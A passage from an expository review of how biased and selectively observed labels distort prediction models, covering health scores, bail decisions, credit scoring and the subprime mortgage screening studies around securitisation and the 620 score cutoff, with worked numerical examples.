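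Adding race raised the AUC only from 0.606 to 0.613, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.057). It had a larger effect on selection, raising the proportion of Black participants in the half of the sample at highest predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%. The problem here was mainly in an input, and the label, a cancer diagnosis, was comparatively reliable. Zink and colleagues caution that adjusting for race may not help when the label is biased. Whether a health score should include race therefore depends partly on whether it predicts cancer or cost.

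The size of the problem also varies between datasets. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* reports experiments that added label bias to several standard datasets. The added bias caused the most unfairness where the inputs strongly indicated a person's group, and removing such inputs could reduce the harm. In the COMPAS data, even the largest amount of added bias made no significant difference to the study's fairness measure.

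### Alternatives to dropping an input

Mikhaeil and colleagues argue that modelling the error in the label is better than simply keeping or dropping the input. Their method treats the true outcome as unknown and specifies how that outcome produces the record. In the arrest model, the method predicted behaviour better than both the full and the reduced model for every value of β they tried, and about as well as a model trained on behaviour itself. Its errors were also uncorrelated with neighbourhood.

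This success depended on information that a real developer would lack. Because the researchers had written the simulation, they could centre the method's starting assumptions on the true values of β and γ. Wrong values made the predictions worse, and a wrong β brought back the errors linked to neighbourhood. The researchers accept that specifying the process correctly may be unrealistic for crime. The method is still useful when nobody knows which assumption is correct, because a developer can vary the assumption and see how much the scores change.

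Diabetes is a better test because a US health survey records both diagnoses and blood sugar. According to published estimates, 29% of uninsured Americans with diabetes are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. Mikhaeil and colleagues trained models on diagnoses and used these percentages to correct for missing diagnoses. The corrected model classified 86.2% of people correctly, compared with 85.8% for ordinary models, whether or not they used insurance status as an input.

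Dropping insurance status made almost no difference to overall accuracy, but it mattered more for uninsured people, whose risk the full model underestimated most. The corrected model closely matched the true risk for both insured and uninsured people, but it needed an outside estimate of how many cases doctors miss in each group, and no comparable estimate exists for all crime.

The theorem also gives no procedure for finding which inputs to drop when there are hundreds of possible inputs. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, propose starting instead with a list of the factors that experts consider relevant. (Goel also co-wrote the theorem.) They tested this on 1,112 applications to a master's programme, treating the admissions officers' scores as the truth. They then created a biased label by raising men's scores and lowering women's,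 by up to 2.5 points on average on a scale from 4 to 20.

One model used about 1,000 numbers that a language model had extracted from the application documents. These numbers predicted gender almost perfectly (an AUC of 99.6%), even though the researchers had not included gender as an explicit input. As the bias grew, the share of women among the top fifth of applicants fell to almost zero. A second model used 396 measures that the admissions staff considered relevant, such as coursework and work experience, and a third used both sets of inputs.

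The first and third models predicted the biased label more accurately than the second, but the second predicted the original scores best. This agrees with the theorem, though the test favoured the expert list. The staff who helped choose the measures worked in the same admissions process that produced the "true" scores, so the list probably contained most of what determined those scores.

The expert list gave less protection against bias that worked through a factor on the list. Isley and colleagues ran another simulation in which the label unfairly rewarded applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering. The quality of the selected class fell as this bonus grew, because degree subject was on the list as a legitimate input.

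Past arrests pose the same difficulty for a recidivism tool, since few experts would leave them out. In the worked model where neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, the full model overstates predicted behaviour by 0.40 standard deviations for each standard deviation of extra policing. Dropping neighbourhood reduces this to 0.09. The remaining 0.09 comes from the arrest record.

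## Outcomes that are never observed: refused borrowers and detained defendants

The cost and rearrest models described so far were trained on data in which everyone had a label, even if it was distorted. Many people whom lenders and courts assess never get a label. A bank does not find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and a court does not find out whether a defendant it kept in jail would have returned for trial.

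Let D be 1 if the institution approves or releases a person, and 0 if it does not. Labels are selective when Y′ is on record only for people with D = 1. With X for the recorded inputs, a developer can estimate E[Y′ | X, D = 1], the rate among approved people. A lender choosing among new applicants needs E[Y′ | X], the rate if it approved everyone with those inputs. The two differ by

E[Y′ | X, D = 1] − E[Y′ | X] = P(D = 0 | X) × (E[Y′ | X, D = 1] − E[Y′ | X, D = 0])

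For a refused applicant, Y′ is what would have happened after an approval, so nobody can calculate E[Y′ | X, D = 0] from the institution's own files. The error is largest when the institution refuses many people and they differ greatly from approved people with the same records.

### What the loan officer knew

Suppose 1,000 people with identical credit files apply for a loan. A loan officer interviews each one and gathers soft information, which a third party could not record and verify, such as whether an applicant's account of a new job is consistent.

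| Interview | Applicants | Approved | Defaults among the approved | Refused | Refused applicants who would have defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | 600 | 560 | 28 | 40 | 2 |
| Worrying | 400 | 40 | 12 | 360 | 108 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 40 | 400 | 110 |

The bank's records show 600 loans and 40 defaults, so a model fitted to them gives everyone with this credit file a risk of 6.7%. That rate is correct for the applicants its officers approved. But 27.5% of the 400 refused applicants would have defaulted, which makes the rate for all 1,000 applicants 15%. If the bank replaces its officers with the score and lends to anyone below 10%, it will approve all 1,000 and have more than twice the defaults it expected.

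The model can also rank borrowers wrongly. Suppose the bank approves everybody with a second kind of credit file, without an interview, and 10% of them default. The model rates these people as riskier than the first kind, at 10% against 6.7%, although the first kind's true default rate is 15%. A hold-out sample would reveal neither error, because it would also contain only approved borrowers.

The problem goes away if, among people with the same records, approval is unrelated to whether they would default. The institution must also approve some people with every kind of record, so that the developer has outcomes to learn from. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers about what algorithms could achieve only under conditions like these. When judges see more than the algorithm does, it gives ranges instead, and only for particular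 measures of error.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that the second condition is unreasonable where experts make the predictions, since some defendants may have almost no chance of release. They propose that when several decision makers consistently turn down the same kind of case, the developer should label it as if it had ended badly. This may be sensible when the experts are right, but it also adds any mistake they share to the training data.

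### Comparing a model with strict and lenient judges

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, found a way to compare a model with judges without guessing what jailed defendants would have done. It needs a court that assigns cases to judges more or less at random, and judges who differ in leniency. The method, called contraction, has four steps:

1. Find the judge who releases the largest share of defendants.
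2. Rank the people whom that judge released by the model's score. Their outcomes are all on record.
3. Move the riskiest of them from "released" to "jailed" until the share released matches that of a stricter judge.
4. Count the missed hearings among those still released, and compare the count with the stricter judge's.

Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 defendants at random. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 135 miss a hearing. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 84 miss one. From the lenient judge's 900, the model picks out the 200 it rates riskiest, 80 of whom missed a hearing. Removing them leaves 700 released defendants and 55 missed hearings, compared with 84 for the strict judge.

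Random assignment makes the two caseloads alike, so if the strict judge had released 900 people, there would also have been about 135 missed hearings. By jailing 200 more, that judge prevented about 51 of them, while the model would have prevented 80. The comparison holds even if judges have information that the model lacks, because the comparison uses outcomes only for people the lenient judge released.

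Contraction can simulate making a lenient judge stricter but not the reverse, so it cannot test a policy of releasing 95% of defendants if no judge releases more than 90%. It also tests a hybrid policy, in which the lenient judge jails the first 100 people and the model chooses the next 200 to jail. The model alone might have released some of the first 100.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and treats the assignment of judges as an instrumental variable, which changes a defendant's chance of release without otherwise affecting the defendant's behavior. If the lenient judge would release everyone whom the strict judge would, the 200 extra people released account for 51 missed hearings, a rate of about 26%. The rate was 12% among those whom the strict judge released, so the people at the margin were much riskier, as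 one would expect if judges have some skill.

### Bail in New York City

The best-known application is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, who studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model on the defendants whom judges had released. In one simulation, letting the model choose whom to jail cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate. The model could instead cut the jailing rate by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime, but a city could not get both reductions in full.

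"Crime" in these headline figures means failure to appear in court, because New York law required judges to consider only that risk. The figures count missed hearings, so they do not distinguish defendants who fled from those who missed court for ordinary reasons.

The simulation estimates outcomes for people whom judges jailed but the model would release, using the outcomes of released defendants with similar records. If judges jailed people for good reasons that the records omit, those people would be riskier than the released defendants, and the simulation would overstate the gains. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore also compared judges of differing leniency, a method that relies on the random assignment of cases instead. This comparison gives better evidence on whether the model can outperform the stricter judges than on exactly how much would be gained by replacing every judge's decisions.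 The simulation also assumes that the model makes the decisions, whereas a real judge can ignore a score.

### When judges care about something else

A judge who departs from the model's ranking may care about outcomes that the model does not predict. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the omitted-payoff problem.

Suppose a judge thinks one violent crime is as bad as ten missed hearings. One defendant has a 30% chance of missing a hearing and a 1% chance of committing a violent crime, which gives an expected harm of 0.30 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.40. Another has a 15% chance of missing a hearing and a 10% chance of committing a violent crime, which gives 0.15 + 10 × 0.10 = 1.15. The judge jails the second defendant. Someone with data only on missed hearings would count this as a mistake, since the first defendant was twice as likely to miss one.

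Kleinberg and colleagues checked the aims they thought judges were most likely to have. In their simulations every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and it was possible to reduce racial disparities at the same time. This is good evidence against the claim that judges were accepting more missed hearings in order to reduce violence, although arrest records contain errors. The simulations cannot test aims that the data do not record. For example, a judge may release a risky defendant because the defendant is the only carer for a small child, and counts of crimes and missed hearings would not include that benefit.

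UChicago Crime Lab (2024) examines whether New York judges make "systematic prediction mistakes", meaning that they misjudge how likely defendants with particular recorded characteristics are to miss court. It describes the same two obstacles. Researchers do not know each judge's preferences, such as greater leniency towards the young, and judges may see information that is missing from the data. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* covers the work of Ashesh Rambachan, who estimates that at least 20% of the city's judges make such mistakes about misconduct. Because this is a minimum, it does not show that the other judges predict well.

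### Guessing at refused applicants

*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) describes two main ways lenders have dealt with the missing outcomes of refused applicants. The "known good-bad" approach trains and tests the model only on approved borrowers. Reject inference fills in the missing outcomes. A lender may give more weight to approved borrowers who resemble refused applicants in their recorded data, or use a model of approved borrowers to predict how refused applicants would have behaved.

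Neither version of reject inference helps the invented bank, because its approved and refused applicants look identical in its data. Reweighting counts each of the 600 borrowers as 1.67 people, which leaves the default rate at 6.7%. Prediction gives every refused applicant a 6.7% chance of default. A more cautious lender might assume that refused applicants default twice as often as approved ones, which gives a rate of 9.3% for all 1,000 applicants. Another might assume four times as often and get 14.7%, close to the true 15%.

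The bank's records fit all these assumptions equally well. They would be the same whether none or all of the refused applicants would have defaulted. Data on more approved loans would not help to choose between the assumptions, so validating reject inference requires evidence from outside those loans.

### Accuracy and fairness among approved borrowers

Testing a model only on approved borrowers can also give a misleading measure of how well it works. In the ten-borrower example used earlier to explain AUC, the score had an AUC of 0.80. If the lender had used the score to turn away the riskier half and lent only to borrowers A to E, it would measure an AUC of 0.5, no better than chance, because all five have the same stated risk.

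Coston and colleagues warn that such tests are especially misleading about fairness. Suppose each of two groups contains 100 applicants who would repay. The score rates some at 5% risk and others at 25%:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, rated 5% | 60 | 40 |
| Would repay, rated 25% | 40 | 60 |
| Average rating, all who would repay | 13% | 17% |
| Approved, among those rated 5% | 60 of 60 | 40 of 40 |
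| Approved, among those rated 25% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 60 |
| Average rating, approved only | 13% | 9% |

The score is four points too harsh on Group 2 relative to Group 1 among all good applicants, but it appears to favour Group 2 by four points among approved borrowers. The bank had refused most of the people in Group 2 whom the score treated worst, so the test excluded them.

Coston and colleagues measure such gaps over all applicants. They search among models about as accurate as the existing one for the model with the smallest gap between groups. On a credit dataset, they found a model with a smaller gap than the benchmark. For COMPAS, the recidivism tool, they found that the existing scores had a larger gap between Black and white defendants than any comparably accurate model in the search. A lender could hardly defend a score as a business necessity if an equally accurate one had a smaller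 gap between groups.

For refused applicants, however, the method relies on the first of the two conditions above, that approval depended on nothing relevant outside the recorded inputs. That is credible for a bank that automates its approvals and keeps all the data, but it would fail at the bank that used interviews.

### Thin credit files

Refusals also limit the data that later scores use. Someone who gets no loan builds no repayment history, so lenders have less information when that person next applies. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, tested how much this matters by linking credit records for 50 million Americans to property, lender and demographic data.

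Researchers used two kinds of evidence to estimate how risky refused mortgage applicants were. The first was how these applicants repaid other debts, such as car loans. Among approved mortgage borrowers, default on other loans was highly correlated with default on the mortgage, although nobody can check whether that holds among refused applicants. The second was the timing of bank examinations under the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law that encourages banks to lend throughout their local areas. Banks lend more freely just before an examination, so the extra borrowers show how applicants close to the cutoff for approval repay their mortgages.

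Blattner and Nelson found that VantageScore 3.0 predicted later default less accurately for minority and low-income mortgage applicants, with an AUC 7% to 9% lower for these groups. Using a lending model they built around the bank examinations, they estimate that the standard deviation of the score's random error is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others.

Random error can lead to refusals even if it does not make a group look worse on average. Suppose creditworthiness has mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups, and the score's noise has a variance of 0.5 in the first group and about 2.4 in the second, which matches the 2.2 ratio. By the earlier formula for noisy records, a score of 1 then gives an estimated creditworthiness of 0.67 in the first group and 0.29 in the second. If two applicants, one from each group, both score 1, a lender that requires an estimate above 0.5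 approves only the one from the first group. If the cutoff is below the average, noise can instead lead the lender to approve weak applicants.

Fitting a separate model for each group barely narrowed the difference in accuracy, even with machine learning and hundreds of inputs. Differences in what the credit files contained (number of loans, length of history, past defaults and mix of accounts) explained about half the gap. In Blattner and Nelson's simulations, making the scores equally precise cut disparities in mortgage approval by up to 50%. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants went to people to whom lending would have been efficient all along.

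That supports changing what gets into credit files, since a better algorithm helps little when the file is nearly empty. The 50% figure comes from a simulation, though, and depends on assumptions such as normally distributed risk and noise.

### An audit of a fintech lender

In the invented bank, the loan officer's private judgement caused the problem. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, examined a US online lending platform where software makes every approval and pricing decision. The platform gave them every risk variable its model uses, but not the risk score. Their main data were 79,251 three-year personal loans made in 2019, with monthly repayments. They also had 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023, including refused ones. Because the law bars such lenders from recording race or sex, the platform estimated both, mainly from names.

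The audit compared profits because comparing default rates could mislead. A lender that approves everyone below 10% risk will see more defaults in a group with many people at 9% than in a group with many at 2%, even if it treats both groups identically. But if it prices each loan correctly for its risk, returns should be similar across groups.

Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3%, and loans to women 9.1%. The platform aims for higher returns on riskier loans, and its targets for Black and male borrowers were among the highest, so its pricing policy does not explain their lower returns.

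To look for errors in predicted risk, Coots and colleagues trained their own model on the platform's variables, without race or sex. The model underestimated the default risk of Black borrowers, slightly overestimated that of women, and was well calibrated for men and the other racial groups. The platform's actual prices showed the same pattern. At any given interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men, so Black borrowers paid too little relative to their risk and women paid too much.

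This is consistent with Blattner and Nelson, because a score can be too favourable to a group on average and still be unusually bad at distinguishing the group's good borrowers from its bad ones.

Adding race and sex to the reconstructed model removed the miscalibration but barely changed its ranking, raising the AUC only from 0.665 to 0.667. If lenders used this model, approvals would fall by three percentage points for Black applicants and rise by 1.5 for women. Interest rates would rise by an average of 0.8 points for Black borrowers. US fair lending law forbids lenders from using such a model.

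The audit is good evidence about the pricing of loans the platform made, but much weaker evidence about the applicants it refused. As Coots and colleagues acknowledge, a lender could refuse minority applicants at random, price the remaining loans fairly and still pass a test based on profits. The predicted changes in approval rates also depend on a default model that could be trained only on funded loans.

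Automation does not remove all private information either. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) notes that applicants probably know things about themselves that affect whether they accept a loan offer. Coots and colleagues tried to account for this by simulating what returns would have been if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first requested. The gaps remained, but this simulation, too, had to extrapolate from people who took a loan.

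### Random approvals, differing judges and bounds

Institutions can learn about the missing outcomes in three ways, at very different prices.

| Remedy | What it identifies | Main cost or assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Approve some people at random whom the institution would refuse | The average outcome in the group from which it draws | Losses on bad loans, or harm from releases |
| Compare decision makers who get similar cases | Outcomes for people whom some would approve and others refuse | Assignment must be close to random |
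| Calculate bounds | A range for the missing outcomes | A limit on how far refused people differ from approved ones |

Wei (2021) notes in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* that the most common practice is to keep updating a model with data from accepted people only, which can lead to worse decisions than necessary. The most direct remedy is to accept a few extra people to observe their outcomes, and *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (2024) bases its data collection method on this approach.

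Suppose the invented bank lends to 100 randomly chosen applicants of the kind it refuses. If it loses $5,000 on each default and earns $500 on each good loan, it can expect to lose about $101,000 overall. After waiting about two years to see who defaults, the bank would know the default rate for such applicants to within about nine percentage points. A court could release a few randomly chosen defendants whom judges would have jailed, but future victims would bear much of the harm.

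Comparing lenient and strict judges or loan officers costs little because it uses decisions they have already made. But it provides no information about people whom even the most lenient would detain or refuse a loan. It also can't be used with an automated lender that applies one fixed cutoff, because there is no variation in leniency to compare.

The bank can put bounds on the default rate without running an experiment. With no assumptions, the rate for its 1,000 applicants could be anything from 4%, if every refused applicant would have repaid, to 44%, if none would have. *Robust Design and Evaluation* narrows such ranges by assuming a limit on how much average outcomes differ between selected and unselected people with the same records. If refused applicants would default at least as often as approved ones and at most five times as often, the range shrinks to between 6.7% and 17.3%, which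 includes the true rate of 15%. If the bank instead assumes a maximum of three times, the top of the range falls to 12%, below the true rate.

A rough range can still show whether an experiment is worth paying for. At the prices above, the bank breaks even on a group with a default rate of 9.1%. Under the five-times limit, the refused applicants' default rate lies between 6.7% and 33.3%, so the bank cannot tell whether refusing them makes sense. A hundred random loans to these applicants would probably show that it does, since their true rate of 27.5% is far above break-even.

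## How lenders' responses to credit scores weakened the link to default

The default rate at a given credit score depends partly on how carefully lenders choose among people with that score. Lenders may have become less careful in the US market for subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with recent credit problems. In the early 2000s, lenders increasingly securitised these loans, selling them to investors in large bundles, so they had less reason to look beyond the score.

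### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to lose its link to what it measured once an institution uses it to reward or control people. For example, a health insurer that earns more for each diagnosis it records has a reason to record more diagnoses.

The Lucas critique, which the American economist Robert Lucas published in 1976, is broader than Goodhart's law. It holds that a relation estimated under one set of incentives may fail under another, because people change their behaviour. If a state made it cheaper to default on a mortgage, for example, more people with a score of 640 might default, and the old default rate for that score would be wrong even though no one had tried to change a score. A borrower who pays to have a stranger's good repayment record added to her credit file,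 by contrast, is an example of Goodhart's law.

In lending, let x be the hard information about a borrower, such as the score, and y the soft information a lender could gather by asking more questions. Then

P(default | x, loan made) = Σ P(default | x, y) × P(y | x, loan made)

where the sum runs over the possible values of y. A statistical model fitted to past loans estimates the left side. If lenders stop looking at y, the last term changes and so does the default rate, although no individual has become any riskier.

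### Why a lender that sells its loans stops checking

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) modeled this change in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*. In their model, a lender sees an applicant's hard information for free and can pay for soft information. It then sells some of its loans to investors, who can verify only the hard information and the interest rate.

Suppose 100 applicants have the same score and each wants to borrow $100,000. Ninety of them each have a 5% chance of default, and their loans are worth $104,000 on average to whoever holds them. The other ten each have a 45% chance of default, and their loans are worth $70,000 on average. The lender can find out which group an applicant is in through an interview that costs $500.

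| | Lender interviews and refuses the risky ten | Lender approves all 100 without interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Profit if the lender keeps the loans | $310,000 | $60,000 |
| Profit if it sells them to investors who assume it interviews | $310,000 | $400,000 |
| Profit if it sells them to investors who assume it does not | $4,000 | $60,000 |
| Default rate | 5% | 9% |

A lender will interview applicants if it keeps its loans but not if it sells them all, whatever investors believe. Investors who understand this will pay only $100,600 per loan, the average value with the risky ten included, so nobody in the example is misled. But a default model fitted to loans made when lenders still interviewed applicants would predict a 5% default rate for this score, even though the true rate had risen to 9%.

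Selling a few loans does no harm. If investors assume that the lender interviews applicants, and each loan has the same random chance of being sold, interviewing pays as long as that chance is below about 74%. The model of Rajan and colleagues also has such a threshold. It implies that errors in predicted default rates should be concentrated among people with low scores and high loan-to-value ratios (the loan as a percentage of the home's value). Lenders never needed soft information about applicants with excellent scores and large deposits, so the old default rates should still hold for them.

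### Tests on subprime loans from 1997 to 2006

The share of new subprime loans that lenders securitised rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006. Rajan and colleagues, whose database covered over 90% of securitised subprime loans by 2006, found that credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained only 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 but almost 50% by 2006. Rates also became more alike among people with similar scores. The standard deviation shrank by about 6.8% a year for scores below 600 and by about 2.5% a year for higher ones.

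The researchers next found that defaults had become harder to predict. That should not happen if credit scores had improved, which was another possible explanation for lenders relying on them more. The researchers fitted a default model to loans made from 1997 to 2000, using the score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate and the type of loan, with separate weights for borrowers who had and had not documented their income and assets. They then used the model to predict defaults within two years on later loans.

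The model predicted too few defaults for every year from 2001 to 2006, and the error grew over time. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9% defaulted, 7.8 percentage points more than predicted. As the theory implied, the errors were larger for borrowers with low scores and high loan-to-value ratios. From 2003, they were also larger for "low-documentation" loans, for which lenders had less hard information.

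As a placebo test, Rajan and colleagues repeated the exercise within the early period, when lenders' incentives had changed little. They used models fitted to earlier loans to predict defaults on loans from 1999 and 2000. The average error was close to zero for low-documentation loans. For fully documented loans, it was about zero in 1999 and 1.8 points in 2000. The early period was therefore not perfectly stable, but the errors in the later period were much larger.

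Falling house prices cannot explain the errors on loans made up to 2004, because national house prices did not fall in the two years after those loans. They do matter for loans made in 2005 and 2006, so the researchers gave the model the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after a loan, which no forecaster could have known. The table shows how far actual defaults exceeded predicted ones.

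| Default model | Loans made in 2005 | Loans made in 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted once, to loans from 1997–2000 | 14.7 points | 25.5 points |
| Refitted each year to all earlier loans | 8.3 points | 15.1 points |
| Refitted each year, with later house prices included | 4.9 points | 6.1 points |

Rajan and colleagues summarise the last two rows by saying that about half the error remains after controlling for house prices. The share is 59% for 2005 and 40% for 2006. These figures may still overstate the effect of lenders' behaviour. The model's estimate of the effect of house prices comes mostly from years when they were rising, and a fall that leaves people owing more than their home is worth may cause more defaults than such a model would predict. State averages also obscure local crashes in house prices.

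*Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique* argues more generally that economic models break down because of large, unexpected shifts, not because of the Lucas critique. This explanation fits the part of the error due to house prices fairly well. It fits the 2001–2004 loans less well, since the errors on those loans appeared while prices were still rising.

The version published six years later, *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), reaches the same main conclusions. It again reports that a model from the low-securitisation period underpredicted defaults among borrowers for whom soft information is more valuable. It also reports that the interest rate became a worse predictor of default, as one would expect if the rate no longer reflected what a loan officer had learned. Some figures changed between versions. *Mortgage Financing in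 the Housing Boom and Bust* (Keys, Piskorski and colleagues), a survey that shares two authors with the study, cites a 2010 version in which scores and loan-to-value ratios explained 9% of the variation in interest rates for 1997–2000 and 46% for 2006. The 3% in the earlier draft was for 1997 alone, so the figures are compatible.

The published article also puts more weight on information that lenders had but did not report to investors. This brings its account closer to Goodhart's law, because lenders had a reason to make loans that looked good on the reported characteristics even when other facts suggested a worse borrower. The survey describes one large subprime lender that recorded in its database which borrowers were self-employed, and so likely to have less steady incomes, but did not share this with the investors who bought the loans.

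The study's main weakness is that it follows the whole market over time, without figures on how many loans each lender sold, so anything else that changed after 2000 could have contributed. For instance, cheaper funding might have led lenders to knowingly accept riskier borrowers. Rajan and colleagues reply that lenders would then have charged those borrowers more, which would have spread interest rates out, but rates bunched together instead.

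*Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* gives cleaner evidence that incentives alone can have this effect. It studies an experiment in which a bank began paying some loan officers by the volume of loans they made. New loans rose by 31%, and the officers gave more weight to hard information. Approved borrowers looked no different on paper, but the default rate rose by 24%, and the default model imputed to the bank lost its predictive power. The experiment did not involve selling loans, so it does not show how much securitisation contributed to the mortgage crisis.

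Rajan and colleagues point out that fitting a default model to a longer run of data may make its predictions worse, because the data then mix loans made under different incentives. The rating agency Standard & Poor's revised its own model in November 2007, raising predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60%, but lenders had already made the loans by then.

### The dispute over a score of 620

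A sharper test would compare loans made to similar borrowers at the same time, some of which lenders could sell more easily than others. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues described what they believed was such a test in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, which first circulated in 2007 and appeared in a journal in 2010.

The April 2008 draft of "Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?" argued that investors used a rule of thumb that favoured loans to borrowers with scores of at least 620. People who score 619 and 621 are almost equally risky, so if lenders treated them differently, the reason might be that loans above the cutoff were easier to sell. The draft examined more than a million securitised home loans made between 2001 and 2006. Among low-documentation loans, there were more than twice as many just above 620 as just below. Those just above also defaulted more often, by about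 one percentage point when the average default rate was 5%, although their slightly higher scores should have made them slightly safer.

The number of fully documented loans jumped similarly at a score of 600, but defaults did not jump significantly. Keys and colleagues took this as a sign that lenders were neglecting soft information, which matters less when the paperwork is complete.

Bubb and Kaufman (2011), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, offered a different explanation for the same pattern. In 1995 Freddie Mac told lenders in a letter how carefully to check applicants. A score above 660 called for a basic review, one between 620 and 660 for a comprehensive review, and one below 620 for a particularly detailed review. Fannie Mae adopted similar rules, and both companies built the cutoffs into software that lenders used for all kinds of mortgages. Lenders would therefore check applicants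 above 620 less carefully even if they planned to keep every loan.

Such a rule can make sense. Suppose p is an applicant's chance of default, s is the share of future defaulters that a detailed check catches, L is the loss on a default and c is the cost of the check. The check is worth making when

p × s × L > c

If a check costs $500 and catches half of future defaulters, and each default costs $20,000, the check saves money only when an applicant's chance of default is above 5%. Applicants with a 5.1% chance get checked, and those who pass the check default at a rate of about 2.6%. Applicants with a 4.9% chance go unchecked and default at 4.9%, nearly twice that rate, even though the lender has sold no loans.

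The two explanations differ on whether lenders sold a larger share of their loans just above 620. Bubb and Kaufman had data on both the loans lenders kept and the loans they sold. Among loans from 2003 to 2007 that were small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, the default rate rose by 3.3 percentage points at 620, from 23.2%. The share of loans sold barely changed, with an estimated fall of 0.6 points. For larger loans, which went almost entirely to private investors, the default rate rose by 3.4 points and the share sold by only 2.0 points, from 80.7%. In 2008 and 2009, when the private market had nearly disappeared, lenders still made many more loans just above 620 than just below it.

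Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, answered with data on both sold and retained loans. They found that securitisation did affect screening of low-documentation subprime loans, through both the share of loans sold and the time taken to sell them. According to the survey by Keys, Piskorski and colleagues, Bubb and Kaufman had missed this because they combined loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac with loans sold to private investors. When the researchers separated the two markets, low-documentation loans with scores just above 620 were more likely to be sold, and sold more than a month faster.

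But separating the markets requires guessing who would have bought each unsold loan, which Keys and colleagues did from the loan's recorded characteristics. Bubb and Kaufman object that the markets overlapped, since 18% of the loans in their main sample belonged to a private buyer at one time and to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac at another. They also object to singling out low-documentation loans, because asking for less paperwork is itself a way of checking less, and the share of such loans jumps at a score of 620.

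Both sides also cite laws against predatory lending that Georgia and New Jersey passed in 2002 and 2003 and soon weakened. According to the survey, the differences at 620 disappeared while the laws made loans harder to sell, and then returned. Bubb and Kaufman, however, say the published results show no jump in defaults at 620 when the laws were not in force, and a negative jump when they were. They also estimate that the laws did not reduce the share of loans sold in either state. The laws restricted risky lending directly as well, so they would be a poor test of securitisation even if the results were clearer.

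Bubb and Kaufman (2014) make the stronger argument. The instructions to lenders are on record and are enough to produce a jump in defaults at 620, so the jump cannot measure the effect of selling loans. Selling loans may still have had an effect, and Bubb and Kaufman conclude only that the cutoffs cannot be used to study it.

In *Mortgage Loan Securitization and Relative Loan Performance*, Krainer and Laderman (2011) found that adjustable-rate mortgages sold to private investors performed worse than those the lender kept, even after controlling for many risk factors, but found no such difference for fixed-rate mortgages. These comparisons could understate the effect of securitisation, because a lender may have meant to sell every loan and been left with the worst ones.

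Both explanations of the 620 cutoff imply that lenders' use of the score changed what it predicted. Lenders checked borrowers just above the cutoff less carefully, either because investors wanted the loans or because Freddie Mac said they could. As a result, those borrowers became riskier than the ones just below it, even though their higher scores implied lower risk.

### Raising a score without becoming safer

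Lenders' staff can also influence the information used in a lending decision. *Loan officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* examines loans granted on hard information alone by officers who were paid by volume. The officers had no discretion over approvals but still controlled the inputs. When an application fell short of the cutoff, they increasingly made further attempts until it passed. Loans that had taken more attempts were more likely to default.

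Borrowers can also change what their credit files show. In the United States, a credit card holder can add an "authorised user", who may spend on the card but does not have to pay the bill. The card's history usually appears in that person's credit file too. Parents and spouses often do this for good reasons, but some companies sell places on strangers' cards. The buyer's file then shows years of punctual payments that someone else made, although the buyer's income and debts have not changed.

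How much buying a higher score weakens the link to default depends on how many people do it. Suppose 1,000 borrowers have a score of 700 and a default rate of 5%. If 100 people with a 15% chance of default buy their way up to 700, the default rate at that score rises to 5.9%. If 500 do, it rises to 8.3%, so honest borrowers with the same score may have to pay more for loans.

Fair Isaac announced in 2007 that its next score would ignore authorised-user accounts. It reversed this decision in 2008 and said it would instead limit the benefit from accounts that people had added to inflate a score. Ignoring all authorised-user accounts would have stopped the trade in them, but it would also have erased useful history for people who really share a card.

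Rajan and colleagues checked whether inflated scores could explain the mortgage defaults. They expected a temporary boost to wear off, so they looked for scores that fell soon after the borrower got the loan, using data from servicers that handled over 60% of the subprime market. Such falls were more common among high scorers, and documentation made no difference. To explain the pattern of errors, the falls would have to be most common among low scorers and low-documentation borrowers.

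That is good evidence that manipulation did not cause the errors in the default model. It doesn't measure how common manipulation was, because a score can fall after a new mortgage for other reasons, and a buyer who stays on a stranger's card may see no fall. Keys and colleagues also thought it was hard to reach a particular score on purpose without outright fraud, and cited Fair Isaac's estimate that improving a score takes three to six months.

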